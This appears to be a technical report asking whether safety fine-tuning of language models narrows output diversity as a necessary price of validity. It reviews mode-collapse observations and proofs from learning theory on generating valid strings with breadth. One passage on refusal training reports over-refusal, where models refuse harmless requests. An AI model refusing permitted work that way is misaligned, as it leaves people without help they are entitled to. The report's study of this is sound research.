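# Whether safety fine-tuning trades output breadth for validity

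## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model assigns probabilities to strings of text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which yields a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, or fine-tuning, then adjusts the base model to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuned models give fewer wrong or harmful answers than base models, but their answers are also much more alike. Since 2024, theoretical computer scientists have proved theorems about procedures that learn from examples to generate strings. They show that such a procedure often cannot produce only correct strings while remaining able to produce all of them. This report asks whether fine-tuned models lose variety for the same reason, as a necessary consequence of becoming more correct and safe.

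In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave the instruction "Name one reputed job" to Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, and to its fine-tuned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The base model's outputs included an anecdote about a film actress looking for a man to cast, a list of twenty occupations from doorman to taxi driver, and fragments of what looks like a school exam. The fine-tuned model named a job all ten times, answering "data scientist" seven times and "pilot" three times. On a larger set of open-ended requests, Wang and colleagues drew ten outputs per request, counted the distinct meanings among them, and had a separate model score their quality. The base model averaged 8.13 distinct meanings and a quality score of 1.28, compared with 2.58 and 7.62 for the fine-tuned model.

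Losing the film actress and the exam questions doesn't matter, since they were not answers. But "teacher" and "doctor" would have been good answers, and the fine-tuned model gave neither in ten tries.

The observation became widely known through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It compared davinci, a base model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each successive token (a word or piece of a word). When the author rewrote a sentence halfway through, the text usually drifted back to the same ending. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, made the output nonsensical before it became varied. When asked for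 a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Every integer in that range is a correct answer, so favouring 97 did not make the tuned model's answers more correct.

The post at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains on people's judgements of answers. Its author added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with reinforcement learning, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models. So there was early reason to doubt that one training method was responsible.

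### Strings, languages and two goals

The theorems concern a much simpler setting than a chatbot. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a model of learning that Mark Gold formulated in 1967 and Dana Angluin later analysed. In this model, a *language* is a set of strings, here always infinite. A *collection* is a countable list of candidate languages, L_1, L_2 and so on, one of which is the target language K. For a chatbot, K would be the set of outputs that count as correct or allowed. An adversary secretly picks K and lists its strings one by one, in any order, provided that every string eventually appears. The learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate, but nobody tells it which candidate is K or whether its own outputs were right.

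Gold and Angluin studied *identification in the limit*, which requires the learner to always name the right language after some finite time. For most collections of languages of interest, no learner can do this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a weaker requirement, *generation in the limit*, in which every string the learner produces after some finite time must be new and belong to the target language K. They proved that one algorithm achieves this for every countable collection.

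A small example shows why generating is so much easier. Let the strings be the positive integers. One candidate language is N, the set of all of them. For each j, another candidate, L_j, contains every even number and the odd numbers up to 2j − 1. So L_1 adds only 1 to the even numbers, L_2 adds 1 and 3, and each L_j is contained in the next and in N. Suppose the adversary has so far listed 4, 1, 10 and 3. The target K could be L_2, any later L_j, or N. Printing 12 is safe because every candidate contains it. Printing 5 is risky because L_2 does not contain it, although every other remaining candidate does. A learner that keeps printing unseen even numbers therefore never makes a mistake and never has to find out what K is. But if K is N, that learner never prints an odd number, even though every odd number is in K.

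Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, stated the two goals as exact conditions. They treat a trained generator G as a probability distribution over strings. Its *support*, supp(G), is the set of strings that have nonzero probability under G. Let S be the training examples, which in their version are drawn at random from K.

*Validity*, which the paper calls consistency, means that the generator G produces only strings in the target language K (supp(G) ⊆ K). *Breadth* means that G can produce every string in K outside the training examples S (supp(G) ⊇ K \ S). Apart from the training examples, a generator with both properties can produce exactly the strings in K. The paper's formal definition of validity also forbids repeating training examples, but this does not affect its results on breadth. G may fail either condition at first, but the chance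 of failure must shrink to zero as the number of examples grows.

Validity and breadth are each trivial to achieve alone. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model whose only output is the sentence "I am a language model". It never produces a falsehood, so it is valid, but it has almost no breadth. A program that strikes keys at random and stops at a random moment has breadth but not validity, because every finite string has some chance of appearing, including every true and helpful answer, every falsehood and every set of instructions for a poison. Among the integers, a program that can print any number has breadth whatever the target is, but is valid only if the target is N.

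Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed that their algorithm at first generates too broadly, from candidates that reach beyond K, and later generates from ever thinner parts of K. They called this the tension between validity and breadth and left open whether it is necessary. Later in 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues and, independently, Charikar and Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, showed that it is necessary for many collections. Charikar and Pabbaraju used a weaker requirement, exhaustive generation, which is still impossible for some collections. It requires that at some point one could stop supplying examples, let the learner run forever, and find that the examples and all its outputs together cover K.

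The theoretical paper *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) relates failures of validity to hallucination, in which a model fluently produces falsehoods, and failures of breadth to mode collapse. Its example of mode collapse is the worry that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini make writing styles more alike.

"Mode collapse", however, has two meanings. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator best known for images. Kalavasis and colleagues use it when some unseen string of K is missing from the support. In the 2022 post it meant that probability had concentrated on a few outputs, whether or not the others kept a small share. *Narrowing* is a clearer name for the second meaning. If a fine-tuned model gives "doctor" one chance in ten thousand, it has narrowed, and ten samples will almost certainly not contain the word. But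 "doctor" is still in its support, so by the definition of breadth nothing is missing.

### How developers fine-tune a model

Developers usually apply several methods in sequence. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the training data and intermediate models along with the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on mostly checkable answers.

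Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with demonstration answers, raising the probability of each demonstration. It minimises −log π(y\*|x), where π(y\*|x) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answer y\* after the prompt x. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if each prompt has one target answer and nothing constrains the model, this loss reaches its minimum when that answer has probability one.

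Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's preferences between answers. A reward model learns to predict those preferences as a score. The language model then writes answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely while penalising drift from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. When a program can check an answer, as with a mathematics problem, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this reward as taking only two values.

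Refusal training is defined by its content and can enter at any of these stages. A demonstration may pair a harmful request with a refusal or a safe alternative, and a preference pair may rank the refusal above a compliant answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, devised a reward that balances refusing harmful requests against helping with harmless ones. A judge model gives each answer a grade g from 1 to 5. On a harmful request, 5 stands for full compliance and the reward is (5 − g)/4, so a refusal earns 1. On a harmless request, 5 stands for full help and the reward is (g − 1)/4, so a refusal earns 0. Where the model shows its reasoning, a quarter of the reward on harmful requests depends on that reasoning. If the reward covered only harmful requests, a model could earn full marks by refusing everything, which is the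 same problem as with the one-sentence generator. Earlier safety training has made models refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*.

*Safety fine-tuning* is the part of fine-tuning that aims to stop harmful outputs, and it can be a small part. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data mix for Olmo 3, which includes about 2.1 million SFT examples. The safety datasets WildGuardMix and CoCoNot supply 49,373 and 10,957 of these, together about 3%, while one set of reasoning problems supplies 310,572.

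Most studies of diversity measure post-training as a whole. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, come closer than most to separating the effects of its stages. They measured the diversity of Olmo 3's outputs after each stage, on fifteen tasks from summarising to story writing, and found that how much diversity was lost at each stage varied with the training data. But the SFT and DPO data mix safety examples with chat, code and mathematics, so a drop at either stage cannot be attributed to the safety examples.

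There is also evidence that output narrows even when the subject matter is harmless. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by base models and by their fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models' stories varied much less in features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. In the paper's own supervised fine-tuning runs, the more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less varied its output became.

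### The argument in four premises

The reading of lost variety as a price comes apart into four claims:

1. Safety fine-tuning pushes a model towards validity.
2. No learner can have full validity and full breadth.
3. The conditions of that theorem hold for fine-tuning.
4. Measured diversity is what the theorem calls breadth.

If all four were true, a model that became safer would have lost some of the outputs it could produce, and its outputs could not have become more valid without that loss of diversity.

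The easiest of these claims to support is that fine-tuning moves models towards validity. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and used another model as judge. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests and the finished Instruct model to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. The SORRY-Bench rate was 3.0% after SFT alone, but DPO raised it and reinforcement learning brought it only part of the way back down. These figures again cover all of post-training, and the final rate of 3.9%, though low, is not the zero that validity requires.

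The impossibility result holds only for collections in which no learner can identify the target in the limit. This excludes every finite collection and some infinite ones.

It is more doubtful that the theorem's conditions fit fine-tuning. The learner in the theorem sees only strings that belong to the target, while preference training also supplies rejected answers, which look like examples of what does not belong. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that with negative examples, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable collection. They suggested that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

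Diversity is measured from samples, usually ten or sixteen per prompt, whereas breadth is a property of the support, the set of answers the model could give. If ten samples contain seven data scientists and three pilots, they show which answers are likely but not which others are possible.

A rival explanation for the narrowing does not depend on the theorems. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which makes answers that people judge desirable more likely and the alternatives less likely. They add that the same pressure can also make legitimate alternatives less likely. On that account, "teacher" and "doctor" would become rare even in a setting where full validity and full breadth were both achievable, so validity would not require the loss.

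## Why no learner can produce every valid string and nothing else

The mathematical proof that no learner can have both full validity and full breadth depends on what the learner sees. An adversary lists the strings of the target language K, possibly with repeats. S_t is the set of strings the learner has seen after t steps. The learner sees only positive examples, meaning strings that belong to K, and never a string marked as wrong.

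A guess that is too large is much harder to correct than one that leaves out part of K. If the guess leaves out part of K, the adversary will eventually list a string that it lacks. But if the guess contains all of K plus other strings, no example will ever contradict it, because every example comes from K.

### Gold's result and Angluin's condition

As Kalavasis and colleagues recount, Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can identify the target language in any finite collection. It can also do so in the collection of all finite languages, by always guessing exactly the strings it has seen. But if that collection also contains a single infinite language, no learner can identify every member. After any number of examples, the target may be the finite set seen so far or the infinite language, and whichever the learner guesses, the adversary can choose later examples that make the guess wrong.

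The earlier collection of N and the languages L_j has the same structure, although all its languages are infinite. Each L_j contains every even number and the odd numbers up to 2j − 1, so each is contained in the next, and their union is N. We call this collection the *nested example*.

In 1980 Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Each language L in the collection must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the collection both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the adversary has listed all of T, the target cannot be a proper subset of L, so the learner can guess L without risking a guess that is too large.

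A learner can use tell-tales by guessing the first language on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. Suppose a wrong language L comes before K on the list. If L lacks a string of K, the adversary eventually lists that string, which rules L out. If L contains all of K and more, then L's tell-tale cannot lie entirely in K, since K would then be the kind of smaller language that the condition forbids. Part of the tell-tale therefore never appears, so the learner never guesses L.

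In the nested example, the single number 2j − 1 is a tell-tale for each L_j, because any language in the collection that contains it is either L_j itself or larger. N has no tell-tale, because every finite set T of positive integers is contained in some L_m, which is a proper subset of N. To see this, let 2m − 1 be the largest odd member of T, or let m be 1 if T has none. L_m then contains all of T, because it contains every even number and every odd number up to 2m − 1. A finite set of examples therefore never rules out every target smaller than N, so no learner can identify every language in the collection.

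Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that a learner running on a computer also needs a procedure that lists the tell-tales. Angluin showed that the existence of tell-tales is not enough for such a learner.

### How the Kleinberg–Mullainathan algorithm works

Generation requires much less than identification, but the obvious method still fails. That method is to go down the list of candidates in order, generate from the first one that fits the examples, and move on when an example rules it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain that the learner can get stuck on a candidate that is too broad. For example, if N comes first on the list and the target is L_2, no example ever rules out N, so the learner may keep printing 5, 7, 9 and later odd numbers.

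A learner is safe if it prints only strings that belong to every remaining candidate, like the even numbers in the nested example. But some collections have no such strings beyond those already seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which each language is an arithmetic progression together with an arbitrary finite set of integers. Everything seen so far might have come from the finite set, so the progression could be any one, and no unseen integer belongs to every remaining candidate.

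Their algorithm combines the two ideas. At step t it takes the first t languages on the list and keeps the *consistent* ones, those that contain every example so far. It marks a consistent language as *critical* if that language lies inside every consistent language before it on the list. The first consistent language is always critical. Each critical language lies inside the earlier ones, so they form a descending chain. The algorithm prints the first unseen string of the last language in this chain.

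Suppose the list runs N, L_1, L_2, L_3 and so on, and the adversary has shown 4, 1, 10 and 3. At step 4 the algorithm considers the first four languages. L_1 is inconsistent because it lacks 3. N is critical because it is the first consistent language, and L_2 is critical because it lies inside N. L_3 is consistent but not critical, because it contains 5, which L_2 lacks. The critical languages form the chain N ⊃ L_2, and the algorithm prints 2, the smallest unseen member of L_2.

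The output eventually becomes valid because only finitely many languages come before K on the list. Each of these that doesn't contain all of K is missing some string of K, and is ruled out when the adversary eventually shows that string. After that, every consistent language before K contains K, so K is critical from then on. Once the algorithm has also reached K's position, the last language in the chain is either K or a critical language further down the list, which must be a subset of K. Every string the algorithm prints then belongs to K, although the algorithm cannot detect when this point has come.

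As described, the method requires checking whether one infinite language is contained in another, which a computer may be unable to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this check by comparing only finite initial parts of the languages and lengthening them as the game goes on.

The rule that makes the output valid also reduces its breadth. The algorithm cannot determine where K sits in the chain, so it takes the smallest language in the chain. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes this caution as natural because a learner generally cannot identify the target. In the nested example, if the target is N, the algorithm prints from some L_j once it reaches one that contains the examples, so it omits every odd number above 2j − 1.

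In other collections the range shrinks without limit. One such collection extends the nested example by adding, for every k and every finite set V, the language made up of V and the multiples of 2^k. Suppose the target is N again and the adversary repeats old examples for a while. As the algorithm works down the list, it keeps reaching languages that consist of the examples seen so far and the multiples of a higher power of 2 than any before. Each of these lies inside all the earlier consistent languages, so it becomes the new end of the chain. The algorithm may then print from a quarter of the integers, later from an eighth, and so on. Kleinberg and Wei showed that a different algorithm can avoid this unlimited shrinking.

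### A proof for the nested example

Breadth can't be measured if the learner offers only one string at a time, so let its output at step t be the set G_t of strings it could produce if the examples stopped there. From some step on, G_t must be valid (G_t ⊆ K) and have full breadth, meaning that it contains every valid string not yet seen (G_t ⊇ K \ S_t).

Take any learner that is eventually valid whenever the target is one of the L_j. The adversary defeats its breadth on N in phases.

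1. The adversary starts as though the target were L_1. It shows 1, then 2, 4, 6 and so on. If it went on like this for ever, it would list all of L_1, so a step must come at which G_t lies inside L_1. At that step G_t contains no odd number above 1.
2. The adversary now shows 3 and carries on with the even numbers from where it stopped. Everything shown so far belongs to L_2, and going on for ever would list all of L_2. So a step must come at which G_t lies inside L_2 and contains no odd number above 3.
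3. The adversary shows 5 and continues in the same way with L_3, then L_4, and so on. In every phase it shows at least one new even number before moving on.

No phase can last forever, because the learner would then fail to be valid for L_j, so the adversary completes every phase. Phase j opens with the odd number 2j − 1, and every phase adds the next even number, so the complete list contains every positive integer and is a proper list of N. Yet at the end of each phase j, the learner's set lacks all the odd numbers above 2j − 1, which belong to N and which the adversary has not yet shown. Breadth therefore fails infinitely often, so there is no step after which it always holds.

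The adversary can choose its target before the game starts. A learner is a fixed rule for turning examples into outputs, so the adversary can work out its responses in advance and find either an L_j on which the learner is never valid or a list of N on which its breadth keeps failing. Charikar and Pabbaraju, whose proof this one follows, worked with the set of all integers and the half-lines starting at −i. For that collection, they showed that even a randomised learner cannot succeed at each late step with probability above one half.

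The argument also holds under weaker requirements. At the end of each phase the learner misses infinitely many odd numbers, so it would still fail if it were allowed to omit finitely many strings. It would also fail if the examples and the strings it printed earlier counted toward its output, since there are only finitely many of these at any step. Allowing G_t to contain finitely many invalid strings would not help either, because it would still miss infinitely many odd numbers.

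### The general theorem and the reduction to identification

Kalavasis and colleagues showed by a different route that if a countable collection is not identifiable in the limit, no generator with a decidable support can achieve both validity and breadth for it. The theorem holds whether an adversary lists the examples or they are drawn at random from a distribution whose support is K. In the random version, for every such learner there is some distribution on which its chance of failure does not shrink to zero as it gets more examples. Validity alone is far easier to achieve. For every countable collection, there is a learner whose chance of producing an invalid or repeated string after n examples is at most C·e^(−cn), where the constants C and c depend on the distribution.

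A support is decidable if some procedure can always determine whether the generator has any chance of producing a given string. No such procedure exists for arbitrary programs, because it would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. For a language model that writes one token at a time, it is enough to multiply the probabilities of each token in the string given the ones before it. If the product is above zero, the string is in the support.

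This works however the model computes its probabilities, as long as each step takes a finite amount of computation. It covers top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability p. It also covers a model that calls another program, such as a code interpreter. The theorem requires only that the procedure exist, not that the developers have it or use it.

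The proof turns a valid and broad generator into a learner that identifies the target, which contradicts the assumption that no learner can:

1. After each new example, train the generator on all the examples so far.
2. Go through the first t strings of the domain, which contains every string that any candidate could include. Label a string "in" if it belongs to the generator's support or to the examples, and "out" otherwise. A decidable support makes this possible.
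3. Guess the first language on the list that agrees with all t labels.

If the generator is valid and has full breadth from some point on, its support and the examples together equal K, so all the labels are correct. Every wrong language listed before K differs from K on some string, and once t is large enough, the labels include these strings and rule those languages out. The learner then guesses K and keeps that guess. The third step is Gold's method for learning from positive and negative examples, which he used to show that every countable collection can be identified.

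In the nested example with target L_2, positive examples can never rule out N, but a valid and broad generator would, because its support would not contain 5. The generator would in effect supply the negative examples that the adversary withholds.

The proof needs one more step when the examples are random. Angluin showed in 1988 that random sampling does not make identification possible here, although it does make some problems of sorting items into two classes easier. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened her result. They showed that for any collection that is not identifiable, every learner faces some distribution on which, with probability at least one third, it names a wrong language infinitely often. They then showed that if a learner's chance of error settled below one half, splitting the examples into batches and taking a majority vote would make errors so rare that they would almost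 surely stop. This contradicts their first result, so no learner's chance of error can shrink to zero on every distribution.

### Removing the condition on the generator

The first theorem left open whether a generator with an undecidable support could produce every valid string and nothing else. Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that no generator can do this for the collection of integers and half-lines. Their proof makes no assumption about the generator, but it covers only that collection.

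Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* that a generator can achieve both full breadth and validity for a countable collection of languages if and only if every language in the collection has a tell-tale. This holds for all generators, including ones that no computer could run.

Their proof extends the phases of the nested example to any collection in which some language L\* has no tell-tale. For every finite set of strings from L\*, such a collection contains a smaller language that lies inside L\* and includes the set. The adversary lists strings from one of these smaller languages until the learner is valid and fully broad for it. The adversary then adds the strings of L\* that the listing skipped and starts again with another smaller language that contains everything shown so far. At the end of each phase, the learner's support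 matches the unseen part of the smaller language, so it cannot also match the unseen part of L\*.

The last step uses only one fact about full breadth, which is that a generator cannot have it for two different languages at once. Kalavasis and colleagues call this property *uniqueness*, and their proof applies to any goal that has it. For instance, without tell-tales no learner can guarantee even a model that predicts strings from the target strictly better than strings from any other candidate, or one that has a strictly lower hallucination rate for the target than for any other candidate.

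### Weaker kinds of breadth

A learner fails full breadth if it misses a single string out of infinitely many. *Approximate breadth* still forbids invalid strings but lets the learner omit any finite number of valid ones. Some collections that rule out full breadth allow approximate breadth. In the *one-missing example*, the collection contains N and, for each i, the language of all positive integers except i. This collection is not identifiable, because any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many integers that the target might lack. But the learner can easily achieve approximate breadth by outputting, at step t, every unseen integer greater than t. Once t has passed the missing number, if any, the output is valid and omits only finitely many members of the target.

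Charikar and Pabbaraju and, independently, Kalavasis and colleagues found that a weak version of Angluin's condition separates this collection from the nested example. Under the weak condition, every language L in the collection must have a finite set T of its strings such that any language in the collection that contains T and lies inside L misses only finitely many strings of L. The one-missing example meets this condition because its languages each differ from N by a single number. The nested example fails it because each L_j lacks infinitely many odd numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues add that the regular languages, which a machine with finite memory can recognise, also fail it, although they are far simpler than human language.

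The weak condition also determines when *exhaustive generation* is possible. Charikar and Pabbaraju's term requires that the examples and all the learner's past and future outputs together cover K. Their first definition allowed no invalid strings once the examples stopped, and the revised one allows finitely many. In the one-missing example, a learner can ignore its input and print 1, 2, 3 and so on, which covers K with at most one invalid string.

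*Unambiguous generation* still requires full tell-tales, even though it permits both invalid strings and omissions as long as the learner's set is closer to K than to any other language in the collection. The distance between two sets is the number of strings that belong to exactly one of them. Full tell-tales are needed because no set can be strictly closest to two languages at once. In the one-missing example, only the target itself meets the definition. Suppose the target is all positive integers except 3, and the examples count as part of the learner's set. If the set contains 3, it is closer to N than to the target. If it lacks both 3 and some other number, such as 5, it is equally close to the target and to the language without 5.

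Some of the learners above never stop changing their support. In the one-missing example, the learner with approximate breadth removes one more integer from its support at nearly every step. In practice, training usually ends with a fixed model, so Kalavasis and colleagues also studied *stable* generators, whose support eventually stops changing.

Stability makes approximate breadth as hard as full breadth. In the one-missing example, the adversary can withhold an integer that the learner still outputs. The target may be the language without that integer, so the learner must eventually stop outputting it. The adversary then shows that integer and withholds another. If this continues forever, the target is N and the learner's support never stops changing.

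| Requirement | What the learner may get wrong | Condition if the support may keep changing | Condition if the support must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full breadth | Nothing | Tell-tales | Tell-tales |
| Unambiguous generation | Invalid strings and omissions, if K remains the closest language | Tell-tales | Tell-tales |
| Approximate breadth | Finitely many omissions | Weak condition | Tell-tales |
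| Exhaustive generation, revised definition | Finitely many invalid strings | Weak condition | Weak condition |
| Infinite coverage | Any omissions, if infinitely many valid strings remain | None | Some collections fail |

The entry for exhaustive generation with a settled support needs explaining because Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem on stable generators lists exhaustive generation among the goals that require full tell-tales. That is correct under the first definition of exhaustive generation but not under the revised one. In the one-missing example, a learner that always offers all of N never changes its support, misses no valid number and includes at most one invalid number. Kalavasis and colleagues also require only the weak condition when they analyze stable generators that make finitely many errors.

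Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does as well on this scale as any learner could, provided it can check whether one language is contained in another and may output any string in the last language of its chain except the examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this version achieves full breadth whenever the collection has tell-tales, achieves approximate breadth whenever only the weak condition holds, and generates infinitely many valid strings in all other cases. It does this without being told which case applies.

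### Limits of the impossibility result

The theorem rules out a single learner that is valid and fully broad for every target in a collection, but a learner may still achieve both for most of them. In the nested example, suppose a learner finds the largest odd number it has seen, 2m − 1, and offers the unseen part of L_m. If the target is any L_j, this learner becomes valid and fully broad as soon as 2j − 1 has appeared. It falls short only when the target is N. A learner that always offers every unseen integer is valid and fully broad for N but invalid for every L_j. The theorem therefore does not prevent a particular trained model from having exactly the right support.

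The result is also asymptotic and does not apply to any particular number of examples. On some list, breadth must fail infinitely often, but the failures can be far apart. Suppose we change the learner that offers L_m so that it offers every unseen integer whenever a new odd number has just appeared. Each L_j contains only finitely many odd numbers, so the learner still becomes valid and fully broad for each of them. If the target is N, the learner now has full breadth at infinitely many steps and lacks it at infinitely many others.

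The theorem also does not establish how much breadth a learner must lose for a given gain in validity. Kalavasis and colleagues left open how much of the target's probability a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. The theorem requires a learner to stop offering invalid strings altogether, or all but finitely many of them in the relaxed versions. A learner that may keep infinitely many can have full breadth for every countable collection by offering every string, and the invalid ones can be unlikely. For example, a generator could follow Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise print a random string from the whole domain. Its error rate would eventually be at most one in a thousand, and its support would include every valid string. So the theorem does not require a model to lose any breadth when its error rate falls from one in ten to one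 in a thousand.

Finally, the theorem does not apply to identifiable collections. Removing N from the nested example leaves infinitely many languages that all have tell-tales, and the learner that offers L_m succeeds on every one. Kalavasis and colleagues know of no general way to test whether a collection is identifiable without a powerful extra source of information about it. For a chatbot, whether the collection is identifiable depends on which sets of allowed outputs its developers might have had in mind. If these came from a finite list of possible policies, the collection would be identifiable and the theorem would not apply.

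## How much can be covered when full coverage is impossible

The impossibility theorem does not distinguish between small and large omissions. In the nested example, a learner that prints only even numbers is valid whatever the target is, and so is one that prints only powers of 2 from 2 upward. Neither has breadth when the target is N, but the first can cover up to half of N and the second covers almost none of it. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable case in English: a program that prints "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on meets the definition of generation in the limit.

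### Lower density

Kleinberg and Wei proposed measuring breadth as a share of the target language. Let k_1, k_2, k_3 and so on be the strings of K in a fixed order, and let O be the set of all strings the learner ever prints. The *lower density* of O in K is

μ_low(O, K) = lim inf (n → ∞) |O ∩ {k_1, …, k_n}| / n.

Lower and upper density are both based on the share of the first n strings of the language K that the learner prints at some point. As n grows, this share may rise and fall without settling. Lower density is the lowest level it keeps returning to (the lim inf), and upper density is the highest (the lim sup). A learner that alternately covers and skips stretches of K, each much longer than the last, can have an upper density near 1 and a lower density near 0, so lower density is the stricter measure.

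Density depends on the order in which elements are listed. In numerical order, the even numbers have density 1/2 in N. If we list two odd numbers after each even one (2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 11 and so on), the even numbers have density 1/3. If we put them only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their density is zero. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) interpret the order as a ranking by importance or frequency. People may disagree about such a ranking, but Cai, Li and colleagues proved in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) that one learner can achieve the best possible guarantee for any finite number of orders at once.

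Density over a whole run differs from the breadth of a single model. Each set G_t in the impossibility proof contains everything the learner could print if the examples stopped at step t, so it corresponds to one trained model. O contains one string per step from a learner that receives examples forever. Mehrotra and colleagues compare O to the outputs of an infinite sequence of models.

A high density for O therefore doesn't guarantee that each model in the sequence is broad. Kleinberg and Wei studied learners that name a candidate language at each step and output strings from it. For some collections, any valid learner of this kind must keep returning to languages whose density in K is close to zero, although it can also return to K infinitely often. By their criterion, this happens when the nested example is extended to include the languages made up of a finite set and the multiples of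 2^k.

### The race for new strings

The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have density zero. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with languages L_i that contain the numbers from 1 to i and every number from 2^i upwards. The target is L_1, which is all of N, and the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. After t examples, the last critical language the algorithm considers is L_t, whose smallest unused member is 2^t, so the algorithm prints only powers of 2.

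Kleinberg and Wei found another algorithm that guarantees a lower density of at least 1/8 for every countable collection. They also noted that no deterministic learner can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows the target language K. The learner gets no credit for a string that the adversary has already shown, so the two compete for the strings of K. If the adversary always shows the first string in K that neither side has used, the adversary takes about half of any initial stretch of K.

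The adversary must eventually list all of K, including the numbers that the learner printed first. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) has the adversary catch up at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on by showing the smallest number that the learner has printed and the adversary has not yet shown. These steps are so rare that the learner still gets at most n/2 of the first n numbers, plus a term that grows like log n. The same paper gives an algorithm that achieves 1/2 for every countable collection, so the bound is tight.

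Cai and colleagues later found a simpler algorithm with the same guarantee. It still uses the chain of critical languages but moves down it much more slowly. After its guess has changed τ times, it waits until the guess has stayed the same for 2^τ steps before it considers another language on the list. When an example contradicts the guess, it moves back up the chain to the smallest language that still fits the examples.

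In the nested example with target N, this learner sometimes guesses N and sometimes some L_j. While it guesses L_j, it may lose an odd number outside L_j because the adversary shows that number first. But the learner must earlier have spent a long time guessing N, always printing the smallest unused number. If it guessed N for 2^τ steps, it printed 2^τ numbers smaller than the one it has now lost. Each such loss involves a different τ and a separate group of printed numbers, so there are at most log₂ n of these losses among the first n numbers. Apart from finitely many at the start, every other number that the adversary reaches first can be paired with a smaller one that the learner printed. The learner therefore prints about half of the numbers in N.

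The figure 1/2 comes from the rules of the game rather than from the validity requirement. Cai and colleagues show that a learner printing q strings per step can cover q/(q + 1) of the target. If the adversary must fix its list in advance, a randomized learner can cover 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, in expectation. Even a deterministic learner that knew K could guarantee no more than 1/2 in the original game, so having to stay valid without knowing K does not lower the coverage it can guarantee.

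That conclusion depends on two assumptions about the examples. The first is that they are correct. Mehrotra and colleagues showed that generation in the limit is still possible with infinitely many wrong examples if their share shrinks to zero. But infinitely many wrong examples, however rare, rule out a density guarantee for every countable collection unless the adversary is limited further, for instance by stopping it from showing hard strings too early.

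The second assumption is that the examples eventually include all of K. Real training data leave out many acceptable answers. Kleinberg and Wei therefore let the adversary list only an infinite subset C of K, with lower density α. They proved that the learner can still guarantee output with lower density α/2, but no better in general.

To see why, suppose the adversary shows only a language K that makes up a share α of a larger language K′. The learner cannot tell whether the target is K, shown completely, or K′, shown in part. To remain valid if the target is K, the learner can print only finitely many strings outside K. It can guarantee printing only half of K before the adversary shows it, which is α/2 of K′.

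In the nested example, suppose the adversary shows only even numbers. These belong to every candidate, so the target could be N or any L_j. A valid learner can print only finitely many odd numbers because the target may be L_1. If the target is N, the learner covers about half of the even numbers, or a quarter of N, which is exactly α/2 because α is 1/2 here.

### What infinitely many errors buy

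A learner can cover much more by occasionally risking an invalid output. Suppose it prints the k-th odd number at step k² (1 at step 1, 3 at step 4, 5 at step 9) and the smallest unused even number at all remaining steps. If the target is N and the adversary shows only even numbers, the learner eventually prints every odd number and about half of the even ones, or about 3/4 of N.

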